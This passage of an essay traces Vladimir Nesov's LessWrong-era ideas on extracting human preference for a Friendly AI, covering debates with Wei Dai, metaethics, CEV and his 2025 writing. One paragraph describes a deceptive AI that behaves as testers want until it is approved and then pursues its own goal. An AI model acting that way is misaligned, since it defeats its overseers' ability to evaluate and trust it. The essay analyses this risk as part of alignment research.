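That left automatic extraction, which Nesov favoured mainly because the alternatives looked worse. An "algorithmic trick" for getting preference out of human minds was "not out of the question", he told Dai, and hence worth pursuing. He said he had some ideas but that they were too vague to share, and that he wasn't confident his research would lead anywhere. (In 2011 he gave up on exact extraction.)

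Many different programs can carry out the same strategy, and Nesov strongly suspected that the strategy alone doesn't determine the preference. We may have to look at how a mind computes its behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

Two chess programs illustrate why. Both look three moves ahead and choose the move that leaves them with the most valuable pieces, so they play identically in every position. But reading their code would show that one has the goal of winning and uses the value of its pieces as a rough estimate of its chances, while the other has only an instruction to collect pieces. A much faster computer given the first goal would sacrifice a queen to force checkmate, but given the second it would hoard pieces.

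The example also suggests an answer to Dai's objection about separating true preferences from errors and computing limits, which Nesov's point about hardware had not resolved. The first chess program shows that the separation is sometimes possible, because its code labels the goal and the estimate as such. Nobody knows whether brains have anything comparable. One LessWrong post suggested that there may be no simple algorithm for working out what any given brain state means, because brains may encode different kinds of content in very different ways. Dai's objection was postponed until someone has a method for extracting preferences, and any such method will have to make this separation.

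Nesov had a better answer to Dai's worry about an endless regress of simulated people and new Friendly AIs. Dai had assumed that preference is a copy of what people do. Another commenter admitted making the same mistake, because Nesov had talked about representing preference "in terms of your I/O" (a person's inputs and outputs). Nesov also expected an AI with human preference to care about what happens inside its own computations, such as whether it simulated people being tortured and then deleted them. The regress disappears only under Nesov's definition of preference, and nobody had yet found a way to extract preference in that sense.

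He also thought the definition must be exact and complete before anyone builds the AI. The AI could still be uncertain about what the definition implies, much as we can define pi exactly without knowing its trillionth digit. Nesov expected working out the implications to take "the rest of eternity". But a mistake in the definition itself would be permanent, because one purpose of the AI is to stop preference from drifting.

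### Finding the bugs

Dai raised this danger in a thread about exact copies of people. He had asked readers to imagine 100 identical simulations of our world, whose operators can either keep one running for certain or gamble on a 1% chance of keeping all 100. The expected number of survivors is one in both cases. Dai preferred the certain option and wondered what ethical theory would explain why. Nesov thought this was the wrong kind of question, since the answer is whatever human values happen to be, "which is a lot of irreducible data". He compared theorizing about the content of values to looking for the animals whose shapes best match the continents. He thought we should instead ask how to specify a process that gets the values out of people.

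Dai replied by asking how someone who did that would know that the resulting values were right and hadn't been corrupted by a subtle bug in the theory or the code.

Nesov said he didn't expect a list of values to come out at any stage, so there would be none to check. He wanted to specify a system that would act on the right preference once it was placed in an environment with the necessary information. For human preference, that means an environment with people in it. Its designers would have to understand this "preference-absorbing construction" thoroughly in advance, probably with the help of simple examples. They couldn't debug it on real human data, because there is too much for anyone to comprehend, and they may already have had to "let go" by the time the system is processing it.

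Dai asked whether the examples could be as simple as a hydrogen atom or a microbe. Nesov answered that an atom might be no simpler than a person, because we can keep discovering more about anything in the real world. A simple example has to be simple from the system's point of view, which means a closed world such as a computer model with no connection to the outside. He imagined designers who have spent their whole lives inside a simulation and know nothing about the physics beyond it. They should be able to build an AI that, once released, deals with the outside world as they would want to if they learned about it themselves.

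Such a test might put the preference-absorbing system in a small simulated world with a program whose goal is to cover a floor with blue tiles, but which often miscounts them. If the system works, it finishes the floor without imitating the miscounting. You can check the result because you wrote the program and know which part was the goal and which was the fault, whereas nobody knows that beforehand about a human being.

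A series of tests like this would catch many bugs, but it would justify confidence about humans only if human preferences are built from the same kinds of parts as the preferences in the toy worlds. This is the same objection rwallace raised about compilers, and Nesov's answer to it depended on having a specification. Dai said he only "sort of" understood the plan and still wanted to know whether we could verify the method on examples we understand. He added that every closed mathematical world also exists inside larger ones, and that we may care about both. In his last reply, Nesov addressed only this addition and said it was useless to discuss fine points of such an informal description.

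Testing the finished AI wouldn't help much either, for reasons Nesov had given rwallace. An AI that is smart enough and expects people to judge it by its behaviour will behave as they want until they approve it, then go back to making paperclips. Even an honest AI would be hard to assess, because people don't know what their preference is and wouldn't recognize it if they saw it. All the assurance would have to come from understanding the method used to get human preference, and no such method existed.

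A commenter in another thread, *Is designing "consider the designer's ideals" in an AI difficult?*, described a machine that scans your brain and gives an answer about your values that differs from the one you get by introspection. Either the machine is right and you are wrong about yourself, or it has a bug. The commenter didn't see how anyone could trust the machine without decades of experience showing that scans do better than introspection. That experience would have to come before anyone built an AI that acts on the answers, since Nesov's AI would keep whatever preference it started with.

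## How did preference relate to morality and CEV, and why did Nesov change course?

Nesov's AI would keep whatever preference it started with, so it mattered whether that preference was the right thing to act on. This is partly a question for metaethics, the study of what moral words such as "right" mean and what makes moral claims true. Yudkowsky already had a metaethical theory, and Nesov's view developed alongside it.

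In Yudkowsky's theory, "right" names a fixed standard, roughly the morality you would reach after hearing all the arguments, so far as the result is coherent. As the philosopher Richard Chappell explained it, "right" means something like "promotes X, Y and Z", where these are goods in the world, and it has that meaning because the speaker, suitably idealized, wants X, Y and Z. Murder would therefore still be wrong if Chappell had the desires of a serial killer, because his actual desires fix what "wrong" means in his actual language. A killer who calls murder "right" speaks a slightly different language, in which "murder is right" is true.

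Yudkowsky illustrated this with a man called Gary, who would refuse a pill that changed his preferences because it wouldn't change what is right. Gary's preferences are about things like fairness, not about whatever his brain happens to prefer. Yudkowsky thought of moral facts as logical facts, like the fact that five is prime. Someone could build a mind that cares about prime heaps of pebbles and not about morality, but that wouldn't change which heaps are prime or what is right.

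Nesov's formal preference is a similar standard, since people can be wrong about it. A commenter in the 2010 thread about human values thought it sounded "worryingly like moral realism", the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Nesov replied that every question has a subject matter, and that there are truths about that subject matter regardless of how it was fixed or who is considering it. His example of a file was meant to make this broader point, since no later edit can change what the file contained this morning.

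On Nesov's view, there are moral truths, but not everybody has a reason to follow them. There are truths about a paperclipper's preference too, and the truths about ours give it no reason to stop making paperclips. Chappell thought that morality essentially involves "shared standards common to all fully reasonable agents", and neither Nesov nor Yudkowsky offers such standards. Someone designing a Friendly AI doesn't need them, because the AI only has to act on human values and doesn't have to persuade paperclippers to adopt them.

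The file example has another weakness that matters more for AI design. If the file didn't exist this morning, "the program in the file this morning" refers to nothing, so there are no truths about it to find. Wei Dai suspected that Yudkowsky's "right" might also refer to nothing.

### If human morality doesn't cohere

Dai raised the problem in 2011, in a comment on a LessWrong post that called for many more people to work on the metaethics of Friendly AI. A typical person's morality might not be coherent when extrapolated, in which case Yudkowsky's "right" would refer to nothing. Dai thought the word should still mean something even then. He had no better theory, but he said the correct answer must be at least as good as acting on his current preferences without extrapolation, and "nothing" is worse than that.

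A user called TheOtherDave asked why "right" has to refer to anything. Dai's practical reason was that otherwise an AI built to do what is right would do nothing. His philosophical reason was that "It's right for me to save that child" would be an empty sentence, and he thought he must mean something by it. TheOtherDave answered that a believer can be just as sincere in saying that God commands them to save the child, and that this sincerity is no evidence that "God" refers to anything.

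Nesov replied to the practical reason that if CEV finds no coherence and shuts down, people still have their own minds as they are now, so doing nothing is a sensible contingency plan. He distinguished a useless metaethics, which doesn't help you work out what to do, from a wrong one, which tells you to do things you clearly shouldn't. An AI that stops when its assumptions fail is merely useless. This deals with most of the practical worry, although an AI that cured people's diseases because they currently want to be cured would be better than one that switched itself off.

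It doesn't help with the philosophical reason. Nesov thought that an ethical theory's assumptions should be stated, and that if they fail, we can conclude nothing from it. He was "pretty sure" that Yudkowsky would not conclude that "right" is empty just because a metaethical theory, even Yudkowsky's own, implied it. But then "right" must mean something other than the theory's definition of it, which is close to what Dai was arguing.

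Nesov also questioned why coherence should matter so much. When we ask what a person would think after hearing new arguments, he said, we are looking for ways to improve that person's mind. More reflection is an obvious way, but a one-sided set of arguments can lead a human mind anywhere, so it seems safer to trust the conclusions that different ways of reflecting have in common. Coherence is therefore a rule of thumb that usually helps. The goal is to improve the mind in the right way, whether or not that is the coherent way. Nesov would let the mind reflect on how to reflect, and then on how to do that, using whatever methods it currently thinks best. If a lack of coherence indicates a particular error, the mind can correct it, and if it doesn't, "everything is fine".

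Nesov added that such a mind would have no past mistakes to regret, because regretting something means recognizing an error, and the mind could correct most errors. That doesn't follow, because a mind can make errors it never comes to regret. Someone who argues himself into a cult may end up with no wish to leave, and the more the cult has changed his judgment, the less likely he is to notice that anything went wrong. Comparing him with versions of himself who heard the arguments in a different order would at least show that the order made a difference. Coherence is a useful check because it doesn't rely on the judgment of the mind that may have gone wrong.

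Dai replied that Nesov was describing his own ideas, not Yudkowsky's. As Dai understood Yudkowsky's metaethics, the methods of extrapolating values and testing for coherence have fixed logical definitions, and the person whose values are being extrapolated doesn't get to choose them. Nesov thought fixed definitions belonged in the AI's design but not in the metaethics, because we can always ask whether a different definition would have better consequences.

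Dai seems right about the metaethics, since a standard that depends on each person's current methods isn't very fixed. CEV itself is closer to Nesov's position. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky wanted it "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so people's wishes influence the procedure as well as the result.

The next objection was about people who disagree on the extrapolation procedure. Suppose you trust long reflection and coherence, while I think long reflection is dangerous for an ordinary human brain and coherence has nothing to do with what's right. I would rather start modifying myself after a moderate amount of theorizing. If you controlled the design of a Friendly AI and wanted it to take my morality into account, would you extrapolate me by your method or mine?

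Nesov said he would think about the problem more. He agreed that unnaturally long reflection is dangerous, but thought that 50 years would still be better than six months, and that planning could reduce the danger. For example, groups of people could work for a limited time and then pass their writings on to fresh groups. If a thousand groups worked on how to use the next batch of computing power, they could give little weight to suggestions that came up very rarely and that nobody had vetted further. The groups might use the first batches to study how to train people in rationality, and later ones to work on things like voting schemes.

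This is a reasonable research programme, but it doesn't answer the question. Thinking for longer is one of the two methods in dispute, so using it to settle the dispute assumes that the person who distrusts it is wrong. Nesov's way of dealing with rare suggestions also reintroduces coherence as a sign that a group hasn't gone astray. This check would catch a group that had talked itself into something strange, but not a mistake that people generally tend to make, because all thousand groups would make it.

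### Why Nesov gave up on exact extraction

During this exchange, Nesov mentioned in brackets that he had recently realized that anything an agent explicitly takes into account, including "preference" and "logical correctness", is open to the judgment of the whole agent. When someone asked him to explain, he described how his view had changed.

Nesov wrote that he had long assumed there was some "preference" that summarizes everything we care about, and that one could define it by reference to people, extract it and have an AI optimize it. Preference played the role that "right" or "morality" plays in metaethics. He had avoided the word "utility" because it was too specific and left out the prior.

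His work on updateless decision theory undermined this view. Nesov said he had finally understood the theory in May 2010, though he had already convinced many people that he understood it. He had missed that an agent can control what a fixed definition refers to. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, the definition "the amount of money the agent ends up with" is fixed, but the agent's decision determines whether it refers to $1,000,000 or $1,000.

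Over the following months he noticed that preference is only one of many things needed to specify a decision problem. In his own scheme for making decisions by searching for proofs, for example, two agents could have the same axioms for utility, and so the same preference, but search for proofs in a different order, so that a misleading proof leads only one of them to take both boxes. Another comment in the 2011 thread lists further parts of a decision problem, such as the prior, the response to observations, and a way of deciding when you have thought enough to drop a rule like "don't act yet".

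So specifying what people care about requires the whole human decision problem. Nesov said it took him longer to see that preference should therefore also lose its special connection with "right". If anything is comparable to "right", it is the whole decision problem, and even that is "not quite" the definition, because we can judge it too. An agent may find fault with its preference, its system of inference or its entire design and replace the faulty part, and its other parts can influence that decision. Nesov called the decision problem "merely a set of tricks that the agent is willing to use". Any of these tricks may fail, and none of them specifies what they are all for.

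For people, this means that "no human can know what they care about"; they can only guess, and design heuristics for guessing better. Preference therefore can't be extracted exactly, and a Friendly AI is itself a heuristic, which probably won't capture all of morality and remains open to moral judgment. Nesov warned that the account was "very sketchy" and that he didn't understand it well.

In his argument with rwallace, Nesov had asked of every human inconsistency, "but is it good?", and had treated preference as whatever would answer that question. Now he was asking the same question about preference itself. The philosopher G. E. Moore had used a similar argument in 1903 against definitions of "good". He argued that someone can fully understand any proposed definition and still sensibly ask whether the things it picks out are good.

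But the argument doesn't show that exact extraction is impossible. If preference is only one part of the decision problem, we could try to extract the rest as well. Nesov thought this would still fall short because we could go on to judge the result. That is a good reason to doubt that we would ever know we had the right definition, but it doesn't rule out our having it. When a commenter suggested that it might only look like "heuristics all the way down" because nobody had dug deep enough, Nesov's reply was also about what we could know. He said that this was possible but not plausible, since it would take too much certainty to conclude that something was "the thing itself".

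Even the weaker conclusion is a serious problem for the earlier plan. Nesov had wanted an exact and complete definition before anyone built the AI, because a mistake in it would be permanent. If nobody can know that a definition is free of mistakes, making it permanent is a very bad idea. Dai had asked how anyone would detect a subtle bug in the extracted values, and under the new view bugs are to be expected. But Nesov didn't explain who would do the judging once the AI was running, or how they could make it change.

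### Can a finite mind know its own values?

One commenter thought Nesov had "driven off a cliff". The commenter argued that a human mind is a finite computer, so a mind with a full description of itself could work out its own values. The only uncertainty left would be logical, meaning uncertainty about what follows from facts it already has. This is much like Nesov's own earlier position, when he compared an exact definition of preference to the definition of pi.

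Nesov replied that he was talking about what people can know explicitly, without that qualification. He said you also have to know that you care about logic before you can say that resolving logical uncertainty brings you closer to what you want. He added that everyone knows what they should do "up to moral uncertainty", but admitted that this was unhelpful.

A better reply is that a complete description of a mind may lack the labels that the code of the first chess program had. A list of every neuron and connection in your brain would contain all the facts about you, but you would still need a theory to tell which of them describe your values and which describe mistakes. The commenter's argument works only if a correct theory of this kind exists, which was the point in dispute.

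The commenter then suggested that an AI tasked with proving Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes) from the axioms of ZFC wouldn't be confused about its goal. Nesov answered with questions such an AI would face. How should it convert the Sun into computers when it can't be sure of the consequences? When should it risk an action that might damage its hardware? Should it change its system of inference if the change might make the proof take longer than the universe allows? Does it count as success if the AI destroys itself in every branch of a quantum universe where it fails, so that it survives only where it has the proof?

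Most of these questions are about means. They show that even an AI with a very simple goal needs rules of thumb to pursue it, but not that the goal itself is a rule of thumb. A short program can always correctly check whether a given text is a valid proof from the axioms of ZFC. The question about quantum branches is instead about what the AI's designers meant by proving the conjecture, and they could settle it by stating the task more carefully. We can't separate the goal from the means so neatly for human values, because nobody has anything like the proof checker for them.

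The same commenter refused to accept that we might not care about logic. Nesov wrote that if you have to choose between what's logical and what's right, you ought to choose what's right. Someone asked how the two could ever conflict. Nesov's example was changing your system of inference in a way that makes it much better at finding the facts you need for good decisions, but adds a tiny chance that it is inconsistent.

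Suppose your current system leads you to the right decision 90% of the time, and a new one would do so 99% of the time but has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a contradiction. If you care only about never inferring anything false, you should keep the current system. If you care about decisions, then for a single decision switching is worthwhile unless a contradiction would be more than about 90,000 times as bad as an ordinary mistake. The person who had asked for the example agreed that this was a real conflict.

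This shows that an agent can judge its own logic, but Nesov needed to show that it can judge its preference too. In the example, the agent decides by expected utility and never judges that standard. Nesov went on to say that utility is only a heuristic way of representing what's right, which he called an "unreachable standard", but he gave no example of an agent overruling it. For example, someone might calculate that the best policy is to let an innocent person go to prison, be horrified, and decide that the calculation must have left something out. They have judged and rejected an explicit statement of their preferences. A defender of formal preference would reply that they have only discovered more of the preference they already had, and I don't see how an example could decide between these descriptions.

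The commenter who had wondered about digging deeper also asked how a heuristic could exist without a precise target, since a heuristic is usually an approximate solution to a problem people can state exactly. The commenter wanted to know what guides the design of better heuristics if nobody can define "right", and what "right" refers to. Nesov answered that our current heuristics guide us, though we know they are fallible. He didn't know what "right" refers to, because "knowing would give a definition".

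The first half of this answer is fine. Scientists improved thermometers long before anyone could define temperature well, partly by comparing instruments and working out why they disagreed. This worked because the thermometers all responded to the same thing. If Dai's worry is correct and human morality doesn't cohere, our moral heuristics may not all respond to the same thing, and improving them could take different people in different directions.

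In the second half, Nesov gives up part of what he had claimed in 2010. He had told the commenter who suspected him of realism that once a definition fixes a subject matter, there are truths about it. By 2011 he thought nobody could give the definition. There may still be truths about what is right, but the file example no longer supports that claim, because we can't say which file we mean.

The commenter concluded that Nesov was just describing the situation we are all in, where we use the word "right" without knowing exactly what we mean and rely on the judgment we have. The best we can do is then equivalent to a group of uploaded people improving themselves as well as they can. The commenter mostly agreed with this but didn't think it was a metaethics. Nesov was "glad it all adds up to normality". He said that if this is all we can say about morality now, we should say it, because it's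 too easy to make up explanations and a negative conclusion might direct people's effort elsewhere. This is a very thin account of what "right" means, but it does imply that no explicit set of values should have the last word.

The uploads were originally Nesov's idea. He had suggested that group self-improvement by uploaded humans might be the only way to make a Friendly AI, though he later added that efficient algorithms might compute what such a group would conclude without fully simulating it. Uploading had been a poor model for extracting preference, because an upload copies a person's mistakes too. It suits the 2011 view much better, because if the whole agent is the best available judge of its own parts, it's safer to copy all of it, including the parts that might later recognize the mistakes.

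### Provisional targets

Nesov still held much of this view in a 2020s exchange about CEV. He described the current version of CEV as a provisional answer to a question that people won't be ready to work on directly any time soon. Any version we can write down is a proxy, similar to the real target but not the same. An AI that optimizes a proxy hard enough will find cases where the two differ. Nesov therefore wanted the AI to remain open to correction, to keep improving its statement of the target, and never to optimize a proxy "more strongly than its formulation is correct".

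The other person in the exchange objected to the whole idea of doing what a group wants, because many people would ask a powerful AI to hurt others, and an individual has no defence against it. They said that one version of CEV, which settles disagreements by a sort of parliamentary negotiation, could lead to an AI that builds a separate place of punishment for every heretic. Nesov replied that CEV needn't put the group's values first. There could be boundaries between people, like private property or national borders, with each person's values counting for more within their own boundaries.

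He had also said that if CEV isn't something to aim at, "then it's not a properly constructed CEV". His critic compared this to a man called Bob who wants to build an AI that reduces suffering. Every version of Bob's AI would kill everyone, since the dead don't suffer, but Bob could dismiss each version as badly constructed and never learn that the idea itself was wrong. Nesov thought that improving the proxies by debate was the wrong task, because an AI that needs a fixed target is already doing something wrong. But the criticism is fair, and the process of correction doesn't remove it, because that process can fail and leave people with whichever target the AI had at the time.

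In 2011, Nesov called a Friendly AI a fallible heuristic but didn't explain how that should change what it does. His main addition since then is that the AI should limit how hard it optimizes, in proportion to how wrong its target might be.

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), Nesov argues that humanity may well survive the arrival of superintelligence but end up with only a tiny share of the universe's resources. He doesn't return to whether human preference could be defined exactly. But he writes in a footnote that aligning a superintelligence with weaker beings such as humans is more about their values than their intentions, because the intent of "unreliable weaker entities is not robust". This is close to his old distinction between preference and what people say they want. His "future of humanity" may include few or no biological humans, and it includes very alien AIs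 only if humanity's future would endorse them on reflection.

Nesov said in 2010 that the status quo "has no power", but he gives it more weight in the 2025 post. There he describes non-coercion as one aim a superintelligence could have. Things that already exist would then keep some autonomy because they exist, even if the superintelligence could have made better ones. Nesov compares this to living under the laws of physics, which people obey exactly without having their will coerced. A superintelligence could likewise optimize the world while leaving weaker minds to make their own decisions, and their values wouldn't all have to agree. This is compatible with the older view, since a preference can itself favour leaving people alone.
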